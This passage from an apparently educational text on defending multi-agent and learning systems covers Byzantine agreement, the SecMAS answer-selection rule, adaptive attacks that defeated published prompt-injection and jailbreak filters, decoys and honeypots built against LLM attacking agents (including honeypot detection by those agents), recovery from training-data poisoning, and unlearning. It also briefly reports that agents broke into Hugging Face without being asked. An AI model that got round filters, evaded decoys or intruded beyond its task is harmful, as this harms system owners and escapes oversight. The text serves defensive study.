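If B hears "closed" from A, but C claims that A said "open", then either A or C is lying, and B cannot tell which. Since A might be honest, B has to decide that the street is closed. By the same reasoning, if C hears "open" from A, but B claims that A said "closed", C has to decide that the street is open. A dishonest A can create both situations at once by telling B "closed" and C "open", and the two honest robots then reach different decisions.

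Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each follows the majority. If A is the liar, the other three all have the same three statements and make the same decision. If B, C or D is the liar, the other two receivers each have two true statements and one false one.

A similar argument explains the general case when the robots cannot tell a silent robot from a slow one. Up to $f$ robots may never answer, so each robot can wait for only $n - f$ answers. Any two sets of $n - f$ robots have at least $n - 2f$ members in common. At least one of those is certain to be honest only if $n - 2f$ is greater than $f$, which gives the condition $n > 3f$.

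Five robots can therefore tolerate one liar, but seven are needed to tolerate two. Signatures relax this requirement because C cannot forge an announcement from A. If messages also arrive within a known time, three robots are enough to tolerate one liar.

### When most of the robots are wrong

In these formulas, $f$ has to include every robot that gives false information, whatever the reason. Suppose each of four robots has a 5 per cent chance of running a corrupt policy. If the four chances are independent, more than one robot is corrupt only 1.4 per cent of the time, so an agreement protocol that tolerates one corrupt robot is useful. If all four load the same policy, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them are corrupt at once, and the three extra robots give no protection against that fault.

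Trimming can even remove the only correct report. Suppose four robots share a vision model that misclassifies a wet road as flooded, so each predicts a delay of 100 minutes. The fifth runs a newer version and correctly predicts 10. The depot drops the 10 and one of the 100s, and estimates a delay of 100 minutes.

A shared source can mislead the robots even if none of them is faulty. If all five read the same false notice about roadworks, they will agree that an open street is closed. An agreement protocol cannot prevent this, because it only ensures that honest robots reach the same decision and doesn't check whether the notice is true.

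Yang and colleagues argue that a claim to tolerate a certain fraction of bad agents is incomplete unless the system controls who counts as a member. Suppose an attacker can register fake robots alongside the five honest ones. With $f$ fakes, the condition becomes

$$5 + f \ge 3f + 1$$

This defense works against two fake robots but fails against three. An attacker can easily add a third if registering a robot takes only an email address, so protection against robots that send false information depends on controlling who can register them.

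### Selecting the most typical answer

A depot cannot average written answers as it can numbers. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose SecMAS, a rule that selects one of the answers given by a group of language-model agents. They adapted it from federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model and a server combines their updates.

A manager gives the same subtask to $m$ agents, of which at most $f$ are malicious. SecMAS converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. It then scores each answer by its total similarity to the $m - f - 2$ answers closest to it:

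$$S(r_k) = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l)$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector for answer $r_k$, and $N_k$ is the set of its nearest neighbours. The manager uses the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and $f = 2$, each answer has six neighbours. Even if two malicious agents give identical answers, at least five of each answer's neighbours come from honest agents, so a false answer far from the honest ones gets a low score.

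Wang and colleagues prove that if every honest answer has a similarity above $1 - \epsilon$ to the correct answer, the selected answer has a similarity above

$$1 - C^2\epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m - f - 2}{m - 2f - 1}}$$

This holds even when the selected answer comes from a malicious agent, because such an answer can win only by being close to the honest ones. The condition on the honest answers holds with a probability greater than

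$$1 - m\,e^{-\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely they scatter around the correct answer.

The guarantee is useful only if the honest answers are very good. With ten agents, the formula gives:

| Similarity of every honest answer to the correct one | Guaranteed similarity, $f = 2$ | Guaranteed similarity, $f = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.75 |
| Above 0.95 | Above 0.49 | Nothing useful |
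| Above 0.90 | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |

Even without an attack, the system's final answers in the experiments had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the correct ones. If the subtask answers were equally far off, the theorem guaranteed nothing useful in these tests, and the case for SecMAS depends on its measured results.

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, with two malicious agents in one group. The attackers refined their false answers over up to 15 rounds, using feedback from a copy of the system. They succeeded on up to 100 per cent of tasks against five other ways of combining answers, but almost never against SecMAS, even when they knew its rule for combining answers and could see the honest agents' answers.

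The manager has to set $f$ high enough, because SecMAS became vulnerable when $f$ was 1 and two agents were malicious. When the number of malicious agents is unknown, Wang and colleagues suggest setting $f$ to $m/2 - 1$, which is 4 in a group of ten. This barely affected performance in their tests, but it weakens the theoretical guarantee, as the table shows.

SecMAS did not measurably reduce task performance. Without an attack, it scored 0.88 to 0.90 in the five fields, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the other rules, with no statistically significant differences. Each system ran only five times per field, so a loss of 0.02 could have gone undetected. The larger drawback is probably the computing required, because ten agents have to answer every subtask. When each group had only one agent, there was nothing to compare and the attack always succeeded.

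### Attackers who study the defence

A defence can do well against known attacks and fail as soon as somebody designs an attack for it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection. Others were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. For example:

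| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the user's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters out suspicious text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters out suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a second check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

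On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rates had been as low as 1 per cent for the two defences in the first row and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign.

The attackers had plenty of computing power and could make many attempts, so these figures do not mean that a casual attacker would succeed nine times in ten. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also warn against comparing the percentages directly, because they tested different defences on different tasks.

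In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found attacks that the automated search missed. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 per cent for the search. Even a strong automated test can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. Newer models may resist these attacks better than the models of 2025, but that would not show how well they resist attacks designed for them.

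All 12 defences rely on a model to ignore, recognise or react to hostile text, and the evidence for them was that certain attacks had failed. The finding weakens any claim based on such evidence and is a reason for caution about SecMAS's near-perfect results. Wang and colleagues tested attacks adapted to their rule, but they designed those attacks themselves and did not invite human attackers. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed, especially when the honest answers vary in quality.

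The finding does not affect proofs that cover every attack within stated limits, such as the bound on a trimmed mean, the $3f + 1$ condition, a certificate for small changes or the theorem behind SecMAS. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences, and its restrictions still apply when an attacker fools the quarantined model. An attacker can get past such defences only by finding a case outside their limits or a mistake in the software. For example, the rival courier could steal a robot's key, register a third fake robot, put a box in front of a camera or find an action that the company's rules should not have allowed.

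## Deterring attackers and deflecting them to decoys

The rival courier can still get past a sound signature scheme by stealing a robot and its key. Whether it tries depends on the theft's likely gain, its cost and the alternatives. Deterrence makes the attack look not worth attempting, while deflection offers a decoy that looks more worthwhile.

### What a target is worth to an attacker

Suppose an attacker compares several targets. Let $G_i$ be the gain from a successful attack on target $i$, $C_i$ the cost of trying, $p_i$ the chance that the defender stops and punishes the attacker, and $L$ the penalty. The target is then worth

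$$V_i = (1 - p_i)\,G_i - p_i L - C_i$$

The attacker chooses the target with the highest value, or does nothing if no value is above 0. With invented numbers for the depot's training logs:

| Target | $G$ | $p$ | $L$ | $C$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | 100 | 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Training logs, better protected | 100 | 0.7 | 50 | 10 | −15 |
| Decoy | 80 (apparent) | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 49 |

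At first, the rival gains by attacking the logs. The company can deter the rival by raising $p$ to 0.7, because the rival then does better by not attacking. It can instead deflect the rival by leaving the logs as they are and adding the decoy. The rival then attacks the decoy, which appears to offer less than the logs but looks easier to steal from.

Setting the value to 0 gives the chance of being stopped at which an attack stops paying:

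$$p^* = \frac{G - C}{G + L} = \frac{90}{150} = 0.6$$

Raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.55 would stop more attacks but would not deter this attacker. With $p$ still at 0.4, the company could deter them by raising the penalty above 125 or the cost of an attempt above 40.

All these figures are the attacker's beliefs, so raising $p$ in secret deters nobody. A bluff can deter, until somebody tests it.

Website owners have begun to apply this reasoning to bots that copy their pages for AI companies and others. In Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*, Simon Wistow of the network company Fastly describes deception as a way to "change the economics of attacking". A company that copies millions of pages may give up if each page costs slightly more to copy than it brings in.

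### Denial, punishment and attribution

The formula treats being stopped and being punished as one event. Let $s$ be the chance that the defender stops the attack and $q$ the chance that it punishes the attacker:

$$V = (1 - s)\,G - qL - C$$

Deterrence by denial raises $s$, so that the attack will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment raises $q$ or $L$. Suppose the company stops 70 per cent of attacks but never identifies the attackers. An attack on the logs is then worth $30 - 0 - 10 = 20$ to the rival, so it keeps trying. Without punishment, the company would have to stop more than 90 per cent of attacks to deter the rival. If software cut the cost of an attempt from 10 to 1, the company would have to stop more than 99 per cent. Cheap automated attacks therefore make denial alone a much weaker deterrent.

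Punishing attackers requires identifying them accurately, because false accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose the company punishes an attacker with probability $q$ and an innocent person with probability $q_0$, and the penalty is $L$. Attacking then raises a person's expected penalty by $(q - q_0)L$. With $q = 0.4$, $q_0 = 0.1$ and $L = 50$, the increase is 15, compared with 20 if the company never punished innocent people.

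OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. A network address would not have been enough to identify them. *Improving Security Using Deception* (Almeshekah, Spafford and Atallah, 2013) points out that attackers easily change their addresses and domain names, and suggests identifying them by features that are harder to change, such as their tools, habits and distinctive protocol headers. A decoy gives the defender more time to observe these features.

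They also argue that security specialists have held attribution back by confusing it with counterattack. A company can identify an attacker without "hacking back". Goh (2007), in *Intrusion Deception in Defense of Computer Systems*, rules out hacking back because it may be illegal and may harm bystanders. If the rival sent its forged reports through a café's hijacked router, a counterattack would hit the café.

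### One guard and two targets

Suppose the company can afford one night guard, who will catch anyone attacking the place they are guarding. The depot is worth 100 to an attacker and the robots' charging station is worth 50. The penalty and cost are the same as before.

| Where the guard spends the night | Value of attacking the depot | Value of attacking the station |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the depot | −60 | 40 |
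| Always at the station | 90 | −60 |
| At random, 60% depot and 40% station | 0 | 0 |

Either fixed schedule leaves one target worth attacking, while the random schedule leaves none. With a slightly larger penalty, the rival's expected value from attacking either target would be negative. Even if the rival watches for months and learns the 60–40 split, it won't know where the guard will be on a given night.

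This is a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a random plan and the attacker then responds to it as well as it can. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the method for computing such plans to Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006. In 2008, Pita and colleagues reported using it at Los Angeles International Airport, in a system called ARMOR that randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols. The courier company could use the same method to choose which robots' logs to audit each night.

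Classical security games assume an attacker who calculates perfectly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention a remedy by Halpern and Pass, who reduce a strategy's payoff according to how much computation it takes. The company still has to guess what the rival wants. If the rival cares more about the charging station than the company assumes, the guard will spend too little time there.

### Penalties and learned policies

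If the attacker is a software agent with a learned policy, a court can fine the company that operates it. Deterrence works as before if that company ordered the attack.

The operator may not have intended an attack, though. For example, nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. A penalty still gives the operator a reason to contain its agents. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident that would cost its operator £1 million, the operator should be willing to spend up to £10,000 to remove that risk.

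A penalty affects the policy itself only if it enters the policy's training or reasoning. An adversarial policy trained in a simulator where nobody ever gets caught will act on a real street as if $q$ were 0, whatever the legal penalty. A language-model agent might read a warning and take it into account, but some evidence suggests that awareness of a trap does little to change how such agents behave.

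*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, summarises an experiment by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 language models 174 pieces of information of the kind an attacker gathers, such as file listings and web requests, and asked what the models would attack. The models chose to attack decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for 47 people in an earlier study. Even when a model had written in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it chose to attack it 73 per cent of the time. Models that noticed more traps were no better at avoiding them.

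This was a questionnaire, and choosing a trap probably had no consequences for a model. With $L = 0$ and a tiny $C$, attacking a suspected trap is a reasonable gamble. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a penalty the model cared about would deter it.

### Kinds of decoy

A honeypot is a machine or service with no legitimate use, set up so that attackers will find it. A defender can also plant false records in a real system, or false credentials, such as a password that gives no access but raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Yuill (2006), in *Defensive Computer-Security Deception Operations*, defines defensive deception as misleading attackers into taking, or not taking, specific actions in a way that helps the defence. By that standard, a convincing decoy is useless unless the defender has decided what the attacker should do with it.

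Early tools mostly wasted the attacker's time. As Goh recounts, Fred Cohen's Deception Toolkit made a computer appear to have many well-known weaknesses and could give the intruder a fake password file to crack. LaBrea Tarpit answered connections to unused network addresses and held them open, sometimes for a very long time. Development stopped in 2003 over concerns that a US copyright law had made it unlawful. Yuill's system, Honeyfiles, planted bait files that raised an alarm when anybody opened them.

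Writing convincing decoys used to take skilled work. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tested 210 prompts for making language models write seven kinds of decoys, including logs, databases, invoices and configuration files, and found the results promising.

Decoys can deter as well as deflect. Suppose a fraction $d$ of the targets that look like the training logs are decoys, the attacker cannot tell which, and attacking a decoy always leads to punishment. A real target is worth 30 and a decoy $-50 - 10 = -60$, so a target picked at random is worth

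$$30(1 - d) - 60d = 30 - 90d$$

This falls below 0 once more than a third of the targets are decoys.

False records may also reduce the value of data an attacker has already stolen. Almeshekah and colleagues describe an exercise in which one team broke into another's system and obtained sensitive information. The defenders then planted false information, and the attackers believed it and discounted the true values. A company that can't make a leaked list of customers' addresses secret again may still be able to make thieves doubt the list by planting false addresses.

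Almeshekah and colleagues argue that decoys can satisfy the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle, which only requires a system to stay safe when the enemy knows how it works. Decoys meet this requirement as long as the company would still be reasonably safe if the rival knew about all of them. They are replying to some engineers' objection that decoys are "security through obscurity", which the principle supposedly forbids.

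### Experiments with human attackers

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) summarises the Tularosa study, the best-known experiment with professionals. In that study, 130 professional red-teamers (people whom organisations hire to attack their own systems) attacked a test network. The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that it might. Participants who had heard that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. Announcing decoys therefore has some effect of its own, much as the model predicts when an attacker's estimate of $p$ rises.

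The earlier questionnaire study of 47 people found that deception reduced the chance of identifying a real weakness by about 22 per cent. Prinos and colleagues found no significant reduction for language models, which tended to choose both the bait and the real weakness. A program may be able to pursue both with little extra effort, while a person has limited attention.

### Fixed and adaptive decoys for language models

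The first decoys built for language-model attackers exploited weaknesses particular to those models. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed misleading text, false credentials aimed at language models, and traps that lead an agent round in loops. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these defences protected all eleven practice machines in the original tests. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, whose decoy services contain prompt injections that can disrupt the attacking agent or give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis depends on the attacker's model obeying the injected instructions, and gaining access to the attacker's machine is a counterattack, which raises the legal problems that Goh describes.

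*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tricks on newer models. Four attackers, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, each targeted 15 web applications with known security flaws, making 60 pairs of attacker and application. An attacker had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt, and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

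| Defence | Pairs exploited, of 60 | Tool calls spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed decoys and traps together | 29 | – |
| Cowrie, a scripted imitation of a server | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, with replies from a language model | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare, a decoy that grows as the attacker explores | 0 | 49.9% |

The fixed decoys made no difference to the total. The attacking agents ignored six of the 13 because those decoys were unrelated to what the agents were investigating. They gave up on five others after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents had already found a real way in.

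AgentSnare adds new material to its decoy as the attacker explores. If the attacker opens a configuration file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one, perhaps with the address of a database. Ordinary software checks the new file against a record of what the attacker has already seen, then adds it to the decoy. The database will therefore be there when the attacker looks for it, and anything the attacker changes stays changed. The attackers claimed success 724 times, and 648 of those claims were based on evidence from the decoy.

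The real application remained open to attack throughout, and the attackers kept sending some of their calls to it. AgentSnare used up about half of their limited call budget, and an attacker with 2,000 calls might still find the flaw. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the zero in the table applies only to attackers with 200 calls.

A related system, AgentTrap, was much less effective. It places decoys beside the real weakness and escalates its response as an agent interacts with them. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* that it lowered the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. They describe this as early work and plan many more repeated runs.

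### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues did not rely on attackers preferring the decoy. Their system works in three steps:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts its weak points and designs fake pages, fake endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and false credentials.
2. A router watches each visitor. Touching a decoy, or sending a typical attack to a predicted weak point, confirms the visitor as an attacker.
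3. The router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contains a fake secret.

They tested it against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions:

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with decoys | Only the copy compromised |
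|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not reported |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX often found an exploit that worked, but used it on the copy. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker within six requests and half a minute. In 30 of 110 valid runs with this defence or an extended version, ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine. In five of those reports, it correctly identified something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

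Only 31 of the 40 runs in the second row with decoys were valid, and each task had one counted run per defence. On the 30 tasks that ARTEX had solved without a defence and that had valid runs with one, the results are compatible with a true compromise rate of up to 11.6 per cent. Routing was also easy because the experiment gave the attacker a separate connection. On the open internet, an attacker who changed identity would start again as a new visitor.

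Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test blocking a confirmed attacker, which is the obvious alternative and might protect the real application equally well. The copy could still be useful, because a blocked attacker knows that it needs a new identity, while one deflected to the copy may spend the next half hour attacking something worthless.

### What a decoy adds to a repaired system

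Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of a decoy from that of ordinary prevention. The target was a mock database with a diagnostic page that leaked a working key. A small language model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked it 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Diagnostic page | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
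| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leaks a false key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to stop the theft. The false key prevented nothing more, but it revealed who was attacking, which the defender needs to know to punish them.

The position of the decoy mattered too. In an exploratory run with a different small model, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and planted decoys elsewhere. The agent reached the records in six requests without touching the decoys, since a goal-directed agent with a working route has no need to explore. Ghifiardi ran each set-up only once, so this is only an anecdote, but AgentSnare's attackers ignored fixed decoys for much the same reason.

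The tests by Wang, Roh and Ghifiardi disagree less than they appear to. Decoys placed beside an open weakness did little unless they kept adapting to the attacker. Replacing the weakness with a decoy, or using a router to divert the attacker, worked much better. The courier company should therefore repair its report channel first and then put the fake channel where the old weakness was.

### Counting AI attackers

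Defenders can also use decoys to find out who is attacking. In 2024, Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research put a honeypot on the open internet to look for language-model agents. According to Ghifiardi, it combined prompt injections with timing analysis. An ordinary script ignores a hidden instruction, and a person who follows it usually takes longer than a model. A visitor that obeys quickly is therefore probably an AI agent, although this method misses agents that resist injections.

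Decoys that imitate AI services also attract traffic. *OllamaDrama* (2026) cites a honeypot called HIVE-AI that imitated five such services at a single site and received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 network addresses in 20 days, or about 830 a day. The count includes any requests from ordinary scripts as well as any from AI agents.

### Trapdoors in neural networks

A defender can also build a decoy into a model. In 2019, Shawn Shan and colleagues proposed planting trapdoors in image classifiers. Attackers usually find a small change that fools a classifier by following its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer. A trapdoor is a pattern that changes the answer very easily, so this search tends to end there. For the attacker, the trapdoor is a target with a very low $C$. The defender knows what the pattern does to the network's internal activations and rejects inputs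 that produce the same effect.

In 2020, Nicholas Carlini broke the basic version of this defence. His attack searched for input changes that fooled the classifier while keeping the activations away from the trapdoor's signature, and the defence detected none of the attacks. The designers then amended it. A trapdoor catches attackers who search for the easiest way to fool the classifier, but an attacker who knows about the trapdoor can search for changes that avoid it.

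### Attackers who expect decoys

Cordeiro and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps a language-model attacker. They ran two versions of their agent, Rouxii, with the same models and tools, but gave one an explanation of the known signs of common honeypots. That version identified 97 per cent of the honeypots, compared with 19 per cent for the other, and mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7 per cent of the time. Both versions had seen nearly the same evidence, but the one without the explanation rarely interpreted it correctly.

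The model shows how fragile deflection becomes once an attacker is suspicious. Suppose the rival thinks that the decoy worth 49 is genuine with probability $r$, and expects to lose the penalty and the cost, 55 in all, if it is fake. The rival will still prefer it to the real logs only if

$$49r - 55(1 - r) > 30$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 0.82. A suspicion of one in five is enough to send the rival back to the real logs. If the rival has the same suspicion about every target, however, the decoys start to deter.

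Decoys may work better when the signs that identify them have not been published. Wang and colleagues ran Rouxii against AgentSnare on the same 15 applications. Rouxii exploited three when there was no defence, one with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare. The fall from three to none could easily be luck. Rouxii's claims of success also rested on decoy evidence less often, at 78 per cent compared with 97 per cent for an agent given no warning.

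### Honest users who take the bait

Decoys give few false alarms as long as honest users have no reason to touch them. Almeshekah and colleagues count this among the main advantages of decoys, but it may not hold when the honest users are agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an honest language-model agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the diagnostic page anyway, chose the false key it found there, and lost its access. Reinforcement learners could have a similar problem because they try unfamiliar actions in order to learn.

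The response should therefore be mild and reversible. Ghifiardi's system cut an agent off for 15 minutes, but Roh and colleagues' router never moves a visitor back from the copy to the real application. If it wrongly flagged a customer of the courier company, the customer could change a delivery address on the copy, see a confirmation and never get the parcel. The router never wrongly flagged a harmless program in 117 tests, but that program only followed links and never logged in, searched or uploaded anything.

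### Attacks that move next door

An attacker who gives up on one company may go to another. Suppose two couriers in the town keep similar customer lists, each worth 30 to a thief. If the first raises $p$ to 0.7 and makes this known, the thief steals the second's list instead. The first company's spending has protected its own list, but the town has just as many thefts as before. Displacement matters less when the attacker is the rival courier, who wants these five robots out of Mill Street and gains nothing by attacking anybody else's.

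Hidden protection spreads the benefit more widely. Suppose a share $h$ of all couriers have raised $p$ to 0.7, and thieves know the share but cannot tell which couriers they are. A courier picked at random is then worth

$$30(1 - h) - 15h = 30 - 45h$$

Once more than two thirds of companies have the protection, thieves leave all the companies alone. But each company would prefer to advertise its own protection, because that immediately sends thieves to its neighbours. A decoy shifts less harm to other companies while it keeps a thief busy, but a thief who recognises the decoy can still attack them.

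### Decoys in the training data

A learning system can also learn from its own decoys by mistake. In an earlier example, five invented journeys were enough to turn the robots away from Mill Street. If the company planted a file of invented journeys as bait and the nightly training run read it, the company would poison its own policy. The copy in a system like that of Roh and colleagues poses the same danger, because everything an attacker does there generates realistic false logs.

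If the depot kept the bait in a folder that the training run ignores, an attacker who learned which folders the run reads would recognise the bait. Signing the genuine records with ordinary digital signatures would also expose the bait, because anyone with the public key could see that the false records lack valid signatures.

A message authentication code avoids this problem. It is a short string computed from a record and a secret key, and it looks random to anyone without the key. The company attaches a valid code to every real record and a random string of the same length to every false one. The training server has the key and discards the false records, while an intruder who copies the files cannot tell the two kinds apart. But each robot needs a key to produce valid codes, so someone who steals a robot can check which records under its name are real. If every robot has a different key,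 the thief still cannot identify the other four robots' decoys.

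## Recovering after an attack

Suppose a thief uses a stolen robot's key to put false records into the depot's logs, and the company finds them weeks later. By then the records have changed the policy, the policy has changed where the robots drive, and the other four robots have stored the thief's reports on their maps. The company then has six things to do, in this order:

1. Contain the attack. The company revokes the stolen key, pauses the nightly training and keeps copies of the logs and policies as evidence.
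2. Find out when the manipulation began.
3. Restore a policy and data from before that date.
4. Remove the cause, such as the rule that let one robot submit so many records.
5. Test the restored policy.
6. Return the robots to service, and watch them closely at first.

If a company restores the policy before containing the attack, the attacker may poison it again the next night. Restoring a system without removing the cause of the attack is also risky. OpenAI rebuilt the server its agents had taken over, but the break-in at Hugging Face came four days after the tests resumed.

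### Going back to a checkpoint

The depot saves a checkpoint after each night's training. False records enter on night 12, and the company discovers them after night 30. Each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, so checkpoints 12 to 30 are all suspect. The company loads checkpoint 11, removes the false records from the logs and repeats the training for nights 12 to 30:

$$c_n = \text{Train}(c_{n-1}, D_n^{\text{clean}}), \qquad n = 12, \dots, 30$$

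Here $c_n$ is the policy after night $n$, and $D_n^{\text{clean}}$ is the cleaned log for that night. The company has to run 19 nights of training, which takes 38 hours if each night's training takes two hours. Meanwhile, the robots can run on checkpoint 11, which the company trusts, though its information about roadworks is 19 days out of date.

Even if the company removes every false record, the retrained policy will differ from the one that training would have produced without the attack. The robots followed a poisoned policy from day 13 onwards. If that policy kept them out of Mill Street, the cleaned logs contain almost no trips there after about night 12, so retraining will rely on older data for that street. The company can correct this by sending the robots down Mill Street for a few days.

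### When the starting date is unknown

The company may not know that the poison entered on night 12. Say its investigators think that the attack began on night 12 with probability 50 per cent, on night 8 with probability 30 per cent and on night 3 with probability 20 per cent:

| Checkpoint restored | Nights of training to repeat | Chance that the checkpoint is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19 | 50% |
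| 7 | 23 | 80% |
| 2 | 28 | 100% |

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint means repeating nine more nights of training, or 18 hours, but it raises the chance that the checkpoint is clean from 50 to 100 per cent. Going further back is usually worth it when retraining takes so little time.

But an older checkpoint only helps if the company can also clean the logs it trains on afterwards. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining from scratch fails if unidentified poison remains in the data, because the new model learns the backdoor again. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, so an attacker who planted 500 could still succeed after the company removed half of them. If the company can't tell which records are false, it may have to discard all the logs since night 2 and let the robots relearn four weeks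 of changes in the town.

A good test can narrow down the date of the corruption. If checkpoint 0 is clean, checkpoint 30 is corrupt and the damage persists once it appears, the company can use binary search. It tests checkpoint 15 and finds it corrupt, then finds 7 and 11 clean, then 13 and 12 corrupt. These five tests identify night 12 out of 30 possible nights. This doesn't work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because every checkpoint would pass the test.

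The company also has to keep checkpoints for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. If it kept only the latest 14, the oldest one left on the morning after night 30 would be checkpoint 17. It could keep nightly checkpoints for two months and monthly ones for several years, in storage where the training server can add new checkpoints but cannot alter existing ones.

### Exact unlearning with shards

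Repeating 19 nights of training is wasteful if only a few records were false. Unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. In the exact version, the result must have the same probability distribution as a model that never trained on the data. For a record $d$, a dataset $D$ without it and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D \cup \{d\}), d) \in S] = \Pr[\text{Train}(D) \in S]$$

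This is stricter than differential privacy, which lets each record have a small influence.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to achieve this called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". As in the earlier defence against false training records, separate policies train on separate parts of the logs, here called shards, and vote. If there are 20 equal shards and one log is bad, the company has to retrain one policy, or 5 per cent of the system. If 15 shards contain bad logs, it has to retrain 75 per cent.

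Bad logs reach that many shards quickly. If $K$ bad logs fall into $S$ shards at random, the expected share of the system to retrain is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

| Bad logs | Share to retrain, 20 shards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 60 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time savings disappeared at about three deletions per shard, which is 60 deletions here. A company can do better if it knows which data it is likely to delete together. If each robot's logs go into four shards of their own, a thief with one robot can contaminate only those four, so the company retrains 20 per cent no matter how many records the thief forged.

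"Sliced" refers to checkpoints within a shard. The company adds the shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition, so it can restart just before the slice with the bad log. For one bad log in a random slice, this saves up to a third of the shard's retraining on average. With many bad logs, one will probably be in an early slice, and the saving disappears.

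With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 kinds of image, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each shard had too few examples of each kind. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced this kind of loss.

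Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who ask a company to delete their data, and explicitly did not address poisoning. People who request deletion identify the records to remove, but after a poisoning attack the company has to find them itself. Voting suits robots that choose among four moves, but *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to design other ways of combining the models for tasks such as estimating sums and counts. A courier company that estimates travel times would also need an alternative to voting.

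With learning agents, a bad log in one shard also affects the logs in every other shard, because it affects the vote, which affects where the robots drive. Retraining one policy removes the bad log's direct influence but not its effect on the other logs.

### Approximate unlearning

Retraining a large model can be very expensive, even with shards. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model's weights. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether eight such methods remove poison from an image classifier and from GPT-2, a small language model, which judged film reviews. Each method had the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10 per cent of the computing used in the original training.

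In one attack, the poison was meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows results with 2.5 per cent of the training data poisoned:

| What the researchers did | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Retrained from scratch without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| Used SCRUB, which trains a student model from a teacher | 84.2% |
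| Continued training only the last layers | 63.8% |
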